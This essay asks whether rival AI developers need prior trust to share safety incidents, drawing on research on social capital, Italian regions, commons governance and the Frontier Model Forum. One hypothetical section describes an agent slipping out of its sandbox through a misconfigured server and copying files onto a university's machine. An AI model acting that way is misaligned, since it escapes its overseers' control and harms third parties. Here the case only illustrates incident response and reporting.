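# Whether AI developers must already trust one another to share incidents and build joint safety institutions

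## The question, its terms and the argument

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. They compete, but they also share some risks, since a flaw in one company's safeguards may well exist in another's. Some of them have therefore begun to build joint safety institutions, standing bodies through which competing firms share information, set standards, or test and audit one another. One example is the Frontier Model Forum (FMF), a non-profit that leading developers founded in 2023. Its six member firms in 2026 were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Political scientists and sociologists have debated for decades whether such bodies can work among parties who do not already trust each other, mostly in the context of villages, markets and governments.

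The difficulty is that a developer that discloses a failure shows its rivals what to check in their own systems and gets nothing in return. It also gives evidence to regulators, customers and potential litigants. In its May 2026 issue brief, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, the Frontier Model Forum writes that such exchanges quickly lose their value when participants fear regulatory penalties, competitive disadvantage or legal liability.

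A hypothetical example shows how strong the incentive to stay silent is. Suppose six firms each have one failure to disclose. A firm that discloses loses 2 units, and each of the other five gains 1. If all six disclose, each gains 5 and loses 2, for a net gain of 3. If none discloses, each gets 0. Yet whatever the others do, a firm is 2 units better off keeping quiet, so six sensible firms can all stay silent and gain nothing.

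David Hume described the same trap with two farmers whose corn ripens a day apart. Neither helps the other, and both lose their harvests because they lack "mutual confidence and security". The political scientist Robert Putnam opens his case for the importance of trust with that passage in *Social Capital and Public Affairs* (1994). Hume's phrase includes two remedies, and most of the dispute is about whether security can substitute for confidence.

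### Trust, assurance and social capital

In ordinary speech, trust covers nearly any belief that somebody will behave well. Diego Gambetta, quoted in *The practice of trust*, defines it almost as broadly: we trust someone when we think they are likely enough to do something useful to us, or at least harmless, that we would consider cooperating with them. This definition applies whatever the reason for our expectation, but the reason matters a good deal for rival firms, because a company may expect good conduct as much from a competitor that faces a heavy fine as from one it respects.

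The philosopher and political scientist Russell Hardin gave one reason, which he called "encapsulated interest". In *Trust and Trustworthiness* (2002), he writes that one party trusts another when it thinks the other values their relationship, wants it to continue, and therefore has its own reasons to take the first party's interests seriously. This kind of trust is a three-part relation, "A trusts B to do X", and is limited to particular matters. The sociologist Karen Cook illustrates this in *Trust in Society* (2001) with a person who would trust a friend with her money and her cat but not with her car or her child. A developer might likewise trust a rival to keep a security flaw confidential but not to leave alone the engineer who found it.

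Trustworthiness is a fact about B, namely whether B will do X. Cook reports Hardin's complaint that much of the literature confuses trust with trustworthiness. The confusion matters in practice because a campaign to make firms more trusting does harm if their partners are unreliable.

*Trust and commitment in the United States and Japan* (Yamagishi and Yamagishi, 1994) defines trust as a favourable bias in judging a partner about whom one knows too little, and assurance as the perception that the partner's incentives will make it cooperate. In a survey of 1,136 Japanese and 501 American respondents, the Americans were more trusting of people in general, while the Japanese saw more use in dealing with others through personal relations. The survey measured reported attitudes rather than behaviour, but the distinction is still useful because a group can have a lot of confidence in known partners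 and little trust in strangers, or the reverse. On the Yamagishis' account, committed partnerships provide security but become a liability as better opportunities open up outside them. Six AI firms whose safety teams know each other well might share findings freely and still have no basis for admitting a seventh.

The two accounts classify long-standing partners differently. If two firms behave well because each wants the dealings to continue, Hardin calls their confidence trust, while Yamagishi could fairly call it assurance, because it rests on an incentive. It seems best to define trust as the expectation that another party will act in your interest, or keep its word, where it could gain by not doing so. Assurance is then the expectation that it will cooperate because monitoring, sanctions or its own incentives would leave it worse off if it defected. A rough test is whether the confidence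 would survive without the auditor and the fine. The answer is clear in Hardin's example, which Henry Farrell repeats in *Trust, Distrust, and Power*, of a man holding a gun to someone's head, who can be very sure of obedience and has no use for trust. It is less clear for a firm that keeps a secret mainly because it will want next month's secrets too. A reader who follows Hardin will find more trust among AI developers than one who follows Yamagishi, even if they agree on all the facts.

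Social capital, the wider term, means networks of association, and the norms of reciprocity and trust that go with them, treated as a resource for collective action. Reciprocity here means habitually returning help and withdrawing it from those who don't. The sociologist James Coleman gave the best-known illustration in *Social Capital in the Creation of Human Capital* (1988). Wholesale diamond merchants in New York hand one another bags of stones to examine in private, with no formal insurance against a swap. They can do this because they belong to a close community whose members attend the same synagogues and often marry into one another's families. Coleman explains this through what he calls closure. If B and C both deal with A but never with each other, A can cheat each of them separately, but once B and C are in touch, they can share what they know and punish A together.

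Much of this is assurance. A merchant who substituted a paste replica would lose family, religious and community ties, and the other merchants know it. The standard example of social capital therefore depends partly on the threat of a severe penalty, although no court imposes it.

### Sharing, reporting and response

How much trust a disclosure requires depends on what the developer discloses and to whom. A hypothetical case helps distinguish three activities that people often treat as one. In this case, a company called Alder is testing an agent, an AI system that carries out long tasks by itself, in a computer environment with no intended route to the internet. The agent finds a badly configured download server, uses it to reach the internet, and copies files onto a university's computer.

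Alder's engineers cut the connection, cancel the agent's passwords and help the university clean its machine. This is incident response, which means containing an event and recovering from it. Two days later Alder's lawyers conclude that the event meets a statutory definition and notify the authority named in the statute, which is incident reporting. The following week an Alder engineer explains to her counterparts at five rival firms how the agent got out, and two of them find the same hole in their own test environments. This is information sharing, the continuing and usually voluntary exchange of findings relevant to safety.

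The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes response, reporting and sharing mainly by timing and direction. Response happens in real time and mostly inside the affected company. Reporting goes one way, from company to authority, after an event crosses a threshold, and is usually required by law or by an order. Sharing is continuous and goes in several directions, so it depends heavily on what each participant expects of the others.

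Now suppose that the agent had tried the same server a week earlier and failed because the server was down for maintenance. That was a near miss, an event that could have caused harm but did not. The statute in the story does not cover it and nobody outside Alder knows about it, although the lesson could already have been learned from it. The Frontier Model Forum holds that voluntary channels generally suit such events better than compulsory ones, and warns that over-broad reporting duties may discourage firms from volunteering early signs of trouble. It also says that firms would rationally share less if joining a sharing scheme could itself trigger a duty to report.

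The substitutes for trust also look weakest for near misses. A fine works only if an authority can find out what a firm hid. In the calculation above, a fine makes disclosure worthwhile when the fine multiplied by the chance of detection exceeds the 2 units a firm loses by disclosing. If the authority detects one hidden near miss in a hundred, the fine has to exceed 200 units. Reciprocity has the same problem, because rivals cannot withdraw their help from a firm that hid a near miss if they cannot distinguish it from a firm that never had one.

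A neutral intermediary is a third party that receives reports, removes identifying details and passes on the lessons. It reduces the loss a firm suffers by disclosing an incident. If anonymity cuts that loss from 2 units to 0.1, then at the same rate of detection a fine of just over 10 units is enough to make disclosure worthwhile. The sociologist Carol Heimer, whose chapter Cook summarises, says that parties who lack trust can reduce their uncertainty about a partner or their vulnerability to it. An intermediary mostly reduces vulnerability, though the firms must still have confidence in the intermediary.

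### The argument in five premises

The view that trust has to come first is usually put as a piece of good sense about cooperation, and its parts are hard to see in that form. Set out as an argument about AI developers, it runs:

1. Cooperative institutions work better where trust and reciprocity already exist.
2. The trust comes first, and it causes the better performance.
3. What holds for citizens and their governments holds for rival firms.
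4. In the sharing of incidents, nothing else can replace trust.
5. AI developers do not have enough of it.

The conclusion is that joint safety institutions founded now will fail or do very little until the developers have built trust in one another in some other way.

Premises 1 and 2 come from Putnam, who drew them from a long study of Italy's regional governments and wrote that social capital "seems to be a precondition" for effective government. To explain the correlation he found, he argued that networks of clubs and associations teach people to return favours, spread news about who is reliable, and leave behind patterns of cooperation that people can use again on new problems. Premise 2 requires prior trust, meaning trust that exists before the institution in question is founded. But Putnam also held that successful collaboration creates trust for later collaboration. If so, trust and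 collaboration each produce the other, and anyone defending premise 2 has to show that this process cannot start with the institution.

Coleman gives Premise 3 some support, since he said explicitly that relations among organisations can be social capital for them. But his example was the exchange of information that lets an industry fix prices, and the rest of his paper is about people. He also warned that social capital which helps with one activity may be useless or harmful for another. AI developers differ from members of a choir, who all want the same concert, because a developer may gain from a rival's embarrassment. Close relations between competitors also attract suspicion under competition law, even if they are useful for safety.

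The argument depends mostly on premise 4. Without it, the other premises support only the mild conclusion that an institution among wary rivals will do less well than it might. Coleman's example of diamond merchants is often taken to support the premise. He wrote that without their close ties the trade would require elaborate and expensive bonding and insurance, "or else the transactions could not take place." The first half of that sentence, however, implies that bonding and insurance might replace those ties.

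The members of the Frontier Model Forum signed an information-sharing agreement in March 2025, and the Forum reports that the first year brought concrete safety and security improvements at member firms. The Forum is describing its own work, so it may overstate the gains. If the report is right, either the six firms already had enough trust, which makes premise 5 false of them, or something other than trust made the sharing possible, which casts doubt on premise 4.

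The same brief contains the clearest current statement of the trust-first view. The Forum writes that sharing is "heavily trust-dependent" because it is reciprocal. But two of the fears it then names, regulatory penalty and legal liability, have little to do with rivals. Alder could trust all five of its competitors completely and still keep quiet about an incident for fear of a lawsuit. To address these fears, the Forum asks for clearer legal frameworks and protections, which are a form of assurance.

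The FMF's executive director took a similar position before a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives on 4 June 2026. In *Testimony of Chris Meserole*, Meserole (2026) advised Congress to strengthen existing channels, both those between developers and government and the FMF's own, because "building on trusted relationships will be faster and more effective" than founding new institutions. He also asked for guidance on what firms may share under antitrust and export-control law. His advice should be treated with some caution because he runs one of the channels he recommended strengthening. His claim is also about speed and effectiveness, which makes it much weaker than premise 4.

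Cook, Hardin and Levi make the classic case for the other side in *Cooperation Without Trust?* (2005). They accept that trust is useful but deny that cooperation depends on it. In a small community, concern for reputation can keep people to their agreements. Courts that enforce contracts let business partners trade without trusting one another, and an employer can give great responsibility to someone he does not especially trust if he monitors the work. They also argue that distrust is often the better starting point because it leads people to build safeguards. They cite the American founders, whose suspicion of government produced checks and balances.

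The introduction to *Whom Can We Trust?* (2009), a later volume from the same research programme, uses this argument directly against Putnam. It accepts that there is some evidence that dense civic life and effective government go together, but finds no clear causal link from one to the other. It also claims Hume's support, describing him as an early writer on the institutional bases of agreement. However, a chapter in the same volume by James Walker and Elinor Ostrom concludes from laboratory and field experiments that lasting cooperation must rest on trust and reciprocity, and that outside incentives can sometimes hinder the growth of both.

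Cook, Hardin and Levi seem to be right that cooperation often doesn't require trust, since a great deal of trade takes place between people who don't trust each other. It is less clear whether their substitutes for trust would work for incident sharing. An employer has authority over the workers it monitors, and a court can enforce a contract when someone can prove a breach. Rival developers have no such authority over one another, and a developer that hides a near miss leaves little evidence of the breach.

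### Four meanings of "needed"

Part of the disagreement is about what "needed" means. Someone who says that trust is needed for a joint safety institution may mean that no such institution works unless its members already trust one another. This is the only reading on which AI developers *must* already trust one another. It is also the easiest to refute, since a single institution that worked among mutually suspicious rivals would disprove it.

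The same person may mean only that trust helps, because an institution starts sooner or costs less to run where trust exists. Meserole's advice to Congress is of this kind. Hardly anyone disputes this claim, and it gives no reason to delay founding an institution where there is little trust.

Alternatively, developers may need something to make disclosure safe enough to be worth the risk, with trust being only one of several things that could do so. Coleman's remark about bonding and insurance fits this view, as does most of what Cook and colleagues say. The question is then how much a substitute for trust costs and whether it covers events that no outsider can see.

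Finally, an institution may need trust to keep running and yet produce that trust itself. Heimer's chapter, in Cook's summary, describes how this could happen. Safeguards that people adopt out of distrust limit what they can lose, so they can take small risks, learn how the others behave and come to trust them. Finding that members of a well-run institution trust one another ten years after it opened therefore doesn't show that trust made the institution possible. That would require evidence of how the parties regarded each other before it opened.

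## What studies of regional and local government found

Putnam's study of Italy's regional governments is the main evidence for premise 1, the claim that cooperative institutions work better where trust and reciprocity already exist. In 1970 Italy set up elected governments with much the same structure and powers in most of its regions; five regions with a special status already had their own. Some of the new governments began work in rich northern cities with many clubs and newspapers, others in poor southern towns where people went to a patron when they needed a job or a licence. Putnam compared this to a botanist planting genetically identical seeds in different plots. Because the institutions were nearly the same everywhere, differences in how well they worked ought to come from local conditions.

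### Putnam's Italian regions

In *Making Democracy Work* (1993), written with Robert Leonardi and Raffaella Nanetti, Putnam scored each regional government on twelve measures. Three concern its internal operations: how long its cabinets lasted, how promptly it passed a budget, and how good its statistical and information services were. Two rate its legislation on how broad its reforms were and how early it adopted new ideas. Six cover what it delivered: day care centres, family clinics, instruments of industrial policy, spending on agriculture, spending by local health units, and housing and urban development. The last is bureaucratic responsiveness, for which the researchers asked each region's offices practical questions, about a medical bill or a farm loan for example, and recorded how long a useful answer took. Regions that did well on one measure tended to do well on the others, so Putnam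 combined all twelve into one score of institutional performance.

Putnam then measured the social conditions in each Italian region with an index of what he called "civic community". One part of the index counts sports clubs, choirs, hiking groups and other associations. Valle d'Aosta in the north-west had a sports club for every 377 residents, and Puglia in the south-east had one for every 1,847. Another part is newspaper readership, which in 1975 ranged from 80 per cent of households in Liguria to 35 per cent in Molise.

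The index's other two parts come from voting. One is turnout in five national referendums between 1974 and 1987, which averaged 89 per cent in Emilia-Romagna, in the north, and 60 per cent in Calabria, in the far south. A referendum offered voters no personal reward, so turnout seemed a fair sign of interest in public questions. The other is the share of voters who cast "preference votes" for one candidate on a party's list. A high share counts against a region, because patrons collected such votes in exchange for favours. It ran from 17 per cent in Emilia-Romagna and Lombardy to 50 per cent in Calabria and Campania.

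None of the four parts of Putnam's index measures trust. They record only whether people joined associations, read newspapers and voted. In surveys in 1987 and 1988, people in the more civic regions did express more trust in others and more confidence that their fellow citizens obeyed the law. Most of the index's data also date from after 1970, and only the preference votes, which go back to 1953, describe a region before its new government opened. Putnam relied on a history of civic life reaching back to the Middle Ages to show that the differences were older, but other scholars dispute that history.

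The two scores have a correlation of 0.92, where 1 would mean that a region's civic score predicted its performance perfectly. Wealth explains performance less well than civic community does, although the north is far richer. The central government's funding formula favoured the poorer regions, and many of them had more money than they managed to spend. Campania, around Naples, was economically ahead of Molise and Basilicata but had a visibly less effective government. Lombardy, Piedmont and Liguria were richer than Emilia-Romagna and Umbria but performed less well. Once Putnam took civic community into account, the relation between economic development and performance disappeared.

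Putnam expected political conflict to make regions harder to govern, but found no such relation. Piedmont had plenty of conflict and a successful government, while Basilicata had little conflict and performed below the national average. Politicians in the more civic regions were instead distinguished by their willingness to compromise. In the most civic region, only 19 per cent of councillors agreed that compromise with opponents is dangerous, less than half the share in the least civic regions. If the same holds for AI developers, their readiness to strike deals is a better guide to whether a common body would work than their public quarrels are.

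### Why clubs might improve government

Putnam proposes that networks offer a way out of the dilemma of Hume's farmers, who don't help each other because neither trusts the other to return the favour. A court can punish a broken promise, but Putnam considers third-party enforcement inadequate because it is expensive and somebody has to make sure that the enforcer is honest. Networks make promises cheaper to enforce. In a town with many overlapping associations, a man who cheats his partner in the farm cooperative meets him again at choir practice, where the other singers have already heard about it. The cheat stands to lose several relationships at once, and nobody had to pay for an investigation. Where people also expect that someone will later return a favour done today, they can help without keeping exact accounts.

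Much of what looks like trust here, as among Coleman's diamond merchants, is assurance that cheats will be caught. The correlation would look the same if northern Italians trusted each other's characters instead. The difference matters for AI developers because, if reputation explains the correlation, they need a reliable way to learn how each of them has behaved more than they need mutual goodwill.

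The Italian surveys, however, give reason to doubt that sanctions can replace trust. People in the less civic regions assumed that everyone else would break the rules, and they were more likely to demand stricter law and order. Their governments were also the least able to provide it, because police and officials need some willing cooperation from the public. This is less of a problem for an enforcer whose power comes from outside the group it polices. A national regulator can fine six AI companies whether or not they trust one another, but a body run by the companies would depend on its members for its power and could have the same problem as the Italian governments.

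### The correlation within north and south

Jackman and Miller (1996), in *A Renaissance of Political Culture*, reanalysed the Italian data and used a second data set to test whether culture drives economic growth and stable democracy. They found little evidence of a systematic relation in either data set. A general problem with such tests is their use of composite scores. An average of twelve measures may hide the fact that civic life is correlated with only some of them, and an index that combines newspaper reading with voting makes sense only if both reflect the same underlying condition.

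Ellis Goldberg argued in *Thinking About How Democracy Works* (1996) that northern and southern Italy differ in so many ways that almost anything more common in the north will correlate with good government across the whole country. Suppose, for example, that four northern regions have civic and performance scores of (8, 8), (8, 10), (10, 8) and (10, 10), and four southern regions have scores of (2, 2), (2, 4), (4, 2) and (4, 4). The two scores are uncorrelated within each group, but across all eight regions their correlation is 0.9. The proper test is therefore whether the relation holds within the north and within the south. Putnam had used much the same test to reject wealth as the explanation.

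Solt (2004), in *Civics or Structure*, carried it out on the original data. He began with the index. Its four parts belong together only if they vary together, so he calculated how strongly each one follows a factor common to all four. The table gives the results on a scale from −1 to 1. Preference voting and scarcity of associations indicate weaker civic life, so their figures should be negative.

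| Part of the index | All 20 regions | 12 northern and central regions | 8 southern regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference voting | −0.95 | −0.79 | −0.72 |
| Referendum turnout | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.84 |
| Newspaper readership | 0.89 | −0.26 | 0.58 |
| Scarcity of associations | −0.89 | 0.60 | −0.64 |

The two voting measures are correlated in both the north and the south. But northern regions with higher referendum turnout tended to have fewer newspaper readers and fewer associations, the opposite of what was expected. In the south, both relationships are positive, but neither is statistically significant. "Civic community" as a single condition seems largely to describe the difference between the two halves of the country.

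Solt then tested which parts predict good government. He combined high referendum turnout and low preference voting into a measure of what he calls self-motivated political participation, meaning voting that isn't done in return for a patron's favors. This measure predicted government performance both across Italy and within each half of the country, while newspaper readership predicted it in neither case. Regions with fewer associations tended to have worse government across Italy as a whole, but within each half he could not distinguish the effect from zero.

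That last result is weaker than it sounds. The estimated effect of scarce associations is −0.26 for all of Italy, −0.22 in the north and −0.32 in the south, so splitting the country barely changes the estimate but makes it less precise. In the north the standard error is 0.41, nearly twice the estimate, because there are only twelve regions. The data therefore don't establish whether clubs help.

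He attributes the pattern to accountability. Politicians who govern badly lose office where people vote independently, but not where people trade their votes for favours. Participation was higher in the more developed regions and in those where medium-sized family farms had held more of the land in 1930. On this reading, the better Italian governments owe their quality mostly to assurance, because officials stay honest when voters can remove them.

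A defender of Putnam can fairly answer that turnout and preference voting are two of his own four measures, so half of the index passes Goldberg's test, although the meaning of that half is still disputed. Published replies have tended to address a different objection, that the real cause was the Italian Communist Party, which governed several of the best-run regions and was known for competent administration. Putnam had conceded that this might be a partial exception to his argument, because some less civic regions tended to perform better after the Communists joined their governments. *Re-examining a modern classic* (Barceló, 2016) tested this objection with data on which parties governed each region and how many votes the Communists won, and found that civic community still accounted for the quality of government. This rules out one rival explanation but does not address Goldberg's point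 about north and south.

### Evidence from other countries

Italy has only twenty regions, so evidence from elsewhere is useful. *Trust in Large Organizations* (La Porta and colleagues, 1997) and *Does Social Capital Have an Economic Payoff?* (Knack and Keefer, 1997) each compared about thirty countries and found that governments performed better where people were more trusting. Unlike the Italian index, these studies measure trust directly, by asking people about it. But much of their evidence on performance is people's confidence in their government and subjective ratings of its bureaucracy. People who trust strangers may also trust officials, regardless of how well the officials perform.

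Tavits (2004), in *Institutions or Culture*, avoided much of the problem of national differences by comparing 125 subnational governments within Germany and the United States. She also separated policy responsiveness (whether a government does what its citizens want) from administrative effectiveness (whether it runs its business well), which the Italian score combines. Social capital was associated with responsiveness but not with effectiveness. The concentration of power within the bureaucracy, which is a matter of organisation, did explain effectiveness.

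If her result carries over, only some of a joint safety institution's work may depend on social capital, which is a problem for the trust-first view. Receiving incident reports, removing names and sending out warnings quickly is administration, and good organisation might be enough for it. Deciding which risks the institution should take up, and for whose benefit, is closer to responsiveness, where social capital did seem to matter. The comparison between citizens and companies needs care, because in Germany and America the social capital belongs to the people whom the government serves, whereas the members of an AI safety body would be serving one another.

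These studies support premise 1 only as a loose association. Governments in places with more social capital often do better, at least in some respects. It is unclear how much of that is due to trust, because the best-known study did not include trust in its index, and the part of the index that holds up best is about voting.

### Villages in India and municipalities in Bolivia

Smaller communities are a closer parallel to a club of six companies, since their members know one another and can see who contributes. Milton Esman and Norman Uphoff reviewed scores of rural development cases and concluded that local associations were essential to rural development. They also found that organisations "implanted" from outside often failed, while the most successful ones grew from local initiative in fairly cohesive communities. This is probably the most direct support for premise 1 in the development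 literature, because it concerns new organisations and the communities that received them. The finding does not show whether the implanted organisations failed for lack of trust or because outsiders had designed them badly.

For *Active Social Capital* (2002), Anirudh Krishna studied 69 villages in northern India and interviewed more than 2,000 residents to find out when social capital produces results. Such villages have few registered clubs to count, so he asked about things villagers do together, for example whether they share labour and whether they would deal with a crop disease jointly or individually. He then compared the answers with how well the villages had done in areas such as employment and basic services.

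Villages with a lot of social capital did not reliably do better. They did so mainly where they also had capable agents, often younger villagers with some schooling who knew how to fill in an application, approach an official or talk to a bank. Without such people, a united village could agree on what it needed and still have no way to get it. One can think of the two as multiplied together. A village with 80 units of social capital whose agents can use a tenth of it gets 8 units of benefit, while one with 40 units and agents who can use half gets 20. (The numbers are invented.)

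Krishna's result qualifies premise 1 without refuting it, since the agents needed some existing goodwill to work with. For AI developers, it suggests that warm relations between safety teams may produce very little if nobody has the job of turning them into an agreement that the companies' lawyers will accept. It also suggests that a good secretariat could achieve a lot with moderate goodwill.

Bolivia offers a comparison much like Italy's. A 1994 law gave municipal governments, most of them new, responsibility for schools, health and infrastructure, and about a fifth of the national budget. In 41 rural municipalities in the department of Cochabamba, budgets rose by an average of 1,310 per cent in one year. A second law, in 1996, gave municipalities a quarter of the royalties from commercial logging on their land in return for inspecting forestry, reporting violations and helping local people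 draw up management plans.

Of the 109 municipalities that received royalties, about half offered some forestry services and fewer than a tenth fulfilled the whole mandate. To find out why results varied so much, the political scientist Krister Andersson and a colleague interviewed about 300 people connected with 50 municipal governments in the Bolivian lowlands. The sample was random, and in *Can Decentralization Save Bolivia's Forests*, Andersson (2002) used statistical models to estimate how different conditions changed a municipality's chance of success.

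Communication was one of those conditions. Andersson and Janssen (2003), in *Institutional Innovation and Adaptive Management*, report that municipal governments seldom succeeded alone. The more information passed between national, regional, municipal and community bodies, the more likely forest users were to call the municipal services satisfactory. Satisfaction could reflect personal ties to the mayor, but municipalities with a lot of exchange also had significantly less uncontrolled damage to their forests. Andersson's later article on the same forestry sector, *Who Talks with Whom* (2004), emphasized repeated interaction and found that the degree of connection among all the bodies involved helped to explain why some municipalities governed better than others.

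The findings don't show whether officials who meet every month come to trust one another or behave well only because they expect to meet again. A well-run municipality may also attract visitors and projects, so some of the contact may be a result of its success.

Another study makes it less likely that goodwill was the main factor in building institutions. Andersson's *Local Governance of Forests and the Role of External Organizations* examined 200 groups of Bolivian forest users. The groups rated their relations with non-governmental organisations and with municipal governments equally highly, but only relations with municipalities made them more likely to set up their own rules. He attributes the difference to the motives and abilities of the outside bodies.

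The Bolivian work also describes the obstacle AI developers face. Andersson and Janssen note that some parties gain by withholding information, which keeps others from learning, and that officials have little reason to experiment if they will be blamed for failures. Meeting more often does not help with either problem unless it changes what people stand to lose. In his dissertation, Andersson concluded that success depended largely on arrangements that overcome problems of both motivation and information.

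### Ostrom's rules for shared resources

Elinor Ostrom, who supervised that dissertation, had spent years on groups that manage a forest, fishery or irrigation system together. Each user is tempted to take too much, and if all of them do, they ruin the resource. In *Governing the Commons* (1990) she compared groups that had avoided this for generations, among them Swiss alpine villages and Spanish irrigation communities, with groups that had failed. She drew out eight features that the successful ones tended to share, and called them design principles:

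1. The group knows who may use the resource and where its boundaries lie.
2. Its rules suit local conditions, and what members contribute is in proportion to what they receive.
3. Most people affected by the rules can take part in changing them.
4. Monitors check the resource and the users' behaviour, and the monitors are users themselves or answer to them.
5. Penalties start small and rise with the seriousness and frequency of the offence.
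6. Members have a cheap and quick way to settle disputes.
7. Outside authorities respect the group's right to make its own rules.
8. Where the resource is part of a larger system, the group's rules fit within several layers of organisation.

None of the eight principles requires members to trust each other before they begin. Monitoring and graduated penalties help assure members that others will follow the rules. Settling disputes supports both, because someone has to decide whether a member broke a rule. Clear boundaries also help, because enforcement depends on knowing who the users are. The remaining principles concern fair rules and the freedom to make them.

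Michael Cox, Gwen Arnold and Sergio Villamayor Tomás checked the list against later research in *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management* (2010). They analysed 91 studies that had explicitly or implicitly tested the principles, and found the principles well supported. They also proposed splitting three of them in two. Monitoring, for instance, became one principle for watching the users and another for watching the condition of the resource. Three of the resulting eleven principles concern monitoring and penalties, and there is still none about prior trust.

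Trust may well have played a part too. Ostrom's successful groups were mostly small and stable. Their members had known one another's families for generations and expected to go on living side by side, so a good reputation mattered a great deal to them. If all the successful groups already had some trust, it would not appear in a list of the rules they adopted. Ostrom gave trust a large place in her later work, including her chapter with James Walker. The principles are good evidence that durable cooperation usually includes monitoring and penalties, even among neighbours, but much weaker evidence that these would be enough among strangers.

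Her account of how monitoring works is more useful here than the count. Many irrigation systems give each farmer a turn at the water. A farmer whose turn is ending would like to keep the gate open a little longer, but the next farmer is already there waiting. Nobody pays them to keep watch; each does so because he wants his own water. A farmer who can see the others keeping to the schedule also has less reason to fear that he is the only one obeying it. Because the first penalty is low, a single lapse does not drive anyone out of the group.

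AI developers do not ordinarily have this kind of incentive to monitor one another, because one company's safety failure does not directly deprive another of something it needs, as a farmer who takes too much water does to a neighbor. They could try to create one by requiring each member of a joint body to let a rival's engineers test its newest model before release, with every member taking a turn at both jobs. The testers would have their own reason to look hard, since a weakness they found might also exist in their own model, and they would discover some failures that the tested company would never have volunteered. The scheme would still miss incidents that happen inside a company after testing ends, and rivals would have to open their systems to each other, which requires either some trust or very strict rules about what the testers may take away.

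## Whether trust comes before institutions or grows out of them

The irrigators Ostrom studied had good rules and had also known one another for a long time, and her evidence does not show which came first. According to premise 2, trust came first, and Putnam argued the same about Italy by tracing the north's civic habits back about nine centuries.

### The medieval communes and Putnam's critics

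In the eleventh and twelfth centuries, the Holy Roman Emperor was losing control of northern and central Italy, and many towns there became communes, which governed themselves through their own officials, courts and soldiers. In the south, the Norman conquerors built a strong kingdom that imposed order from above and did not allow free cities. Putnam argued that northerners learned in the communes to collaborate as equals and passed the habit down long after the communes had gone, while southerners learned to look for a patron. To connect the Middle Ages to 1970, he used records from the decades after Italy's unification in 1861. The regions where people joined mutual aid societies and cooperatives in those decades were mostly the ones with better regional governments a century later.

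Sidney Tarrow, a political scientist who had studied the Italian south since the 1960s, replied in *Making Social Science Work Across Space and Time* (1996) that this history leaves out the state. Foreign dynasties had ruled the south for centuries, largely for what they could take from it, and the national government that took over in 1861 did not treat it much better. He argued that southerners had learned to distrust public life from how their rulers behaved. Bad rule could then have caused both the weak clubs and the weak regional governments, with neither causing the other.

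Margaret Levi, later a co-author of *Cooperation Without Trust?*, objected more generally in *Social and Unsocial Capital* (1996). She doubted that belonging to a football club teaches people to trust anyone outside it, and argued that governments can produce trust as well as benefit from it. A fair state gives strangers enough assurance to deal with each other, and after years of dealings without trouble, that assurance may turn into trust.

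We can't decide between these accounts from a correlation between civic life and good government, however strong it is. Two towns could both start with a trust score of 50, and then one could get an honest council that deserves a score of 80 while the other gets a corrupt one that deserves 20. If people's trust moves halfway towards what their council deserves each year, the scores after four years are about 78 and 22. A visitor who arrived then would find much more trust in the well-governed town and might conclude that this trust had produced the honest council, although both towns started with the same level. Putnam's nineteenth-century records predate the regional governments, but Tarrow can answer that earlier governments had already shaped the clubs of the 1870s.

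### What the free cities left behind

A comparison of towns within the north avoids most of the north–south differences that Goldberg complained of. Guiso, Sapienza and Zingales, in *Long-Term Persistence* (2016), made one with 5,368 towns in northern and central Italy, of which little more than one in a hundred had been a commune. They measured what they call civic capital in three ways: the number of non-profit organisations per inhabitant, whether the town had an organ donation organisation, and how much eighth-grade pupils cheated in a national mathematics test. (The testing agency estimates cheating from suspicious runs of identical wrong answers.)

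Former communes have about two more non-profit organisations per thousand inhabitants than other northern towns with similar geography and population. This is a large difference, given that the average is 6.4 in the north and 3.3 in the south. Former communes are also more likely to have an organ donation organisation, and cheating there is lower by about 13 per cent of the average. More of them won a national medal for resisting the Nazis and Fascists in 1943–45, though only 20 northern towns received one. The gap in non-profit organisations shrinks by roughly half when the comparison covers only the 400 or so largest towns, so part of the original gap probably reflected other differences between cities and small towns.

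The history of each commune seems to matter as well. Cities that joined the Lombard League, the alliance that defeated Emperor Frederick I in 1176, have about 2.5 more organisations per thousand people than towns that were never free. Communes that stayed neutral have 1.6 more, and those that sided with the emperor have 1.1 more. The length of independence made much less difference, with an extra century adding just over 2 per cent to the number of organisations.

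Towns did not become communes at random, however. A good position for trade might have produced both a free city in 1150 and a busy civic life in 2000. Guiso and colleagues address this problem by comparing towns according to when they first had a bishop. Most communes began with a sworn pact among prominent citizens, which the town's bishop often guaranteed, so anyone who broke it risked exclusion from the church. Towns that had a bishop by 1000 were more likely to become free, and in the north they have more non-profit organisations today. In the south, where the Norman kings prevented communes from forming, towns with early bishops don't have more non-profits. Northern towns that received a bishop only after 1400 have fewer than other towns. Bishops by themselves therefore seem unlikely to encourage civic life, although southern towns with early bishops do more often have an organ donation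 organisation.

Estimating the effect of having been a commune from the early bishops gives a figure roughly twice as large, about four organisations per thousand people. Errors in the list of communes may have made the earlier estimate too low. But towns with bishops may also have been more important places and stayed so, which would make the larger estimate too high.

This evidence gives Putnam's defenders considerable support. Civic life has apparently outlasted the institutions that fostered it by about five centuries, so it can't simply be a response to whatever government people have now. But those institutions came first. The townspeople swore to help each other, and some towns backed the oath by threatening to exclude people who broke it from trade, a very costly punishment when trade was so profitable. The free cities that supposedly taught northern Italians to trust one another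 therefore relied on assurance from the start.

It is also unclear whether trust is what survived, because none of the three measures records whether people trust one another. Guiso and colleagues suggest that the communes left behind a belief that one's own effort makes a difference. They find that pupils in former communes are somewhat more likely to credit a success to their own work and blame a failure on circumstances, a difference of 13 per cent of a standard deviation. People with such a belief may contribute more to common projects because they expect their contribution to count, even if they remain wary of their neighbours. Civic habits also don't always last. Guiso and colleagues point out that Putnam himself later documented a rapid decline of social capital in the United States.

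### Either side of the Habsburg border

A more recent case is the Habsburg Empire, which collapsed in 1918. Its former border now runs through several Eastern European countries, so villages on either side have had the same formal institutions for about a century. In *The empire is dead, long live the empire!* (2016), Becker, Boeckh and colleagues compared survey answers from people living within a limited distance of that border. People on the formerly Habsburg side trust the courts and police more, and both are less corrupt there. To check that this wasn't just a gradual change from west to east, the researchers repeated the comparison with the border moved to false positions. They also compared trust between individuals, and the results supported the view that the empire had specifically affected trust in public institutions.

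If that is right, the old bureaucracy left behind confidence in officials rather than general trust in other people. A joint safety institution might have a similar effect. If its secretariat handled incident reports honestly for years, it could earn every AI developer's confidence without the developers trusting one another any more than before.

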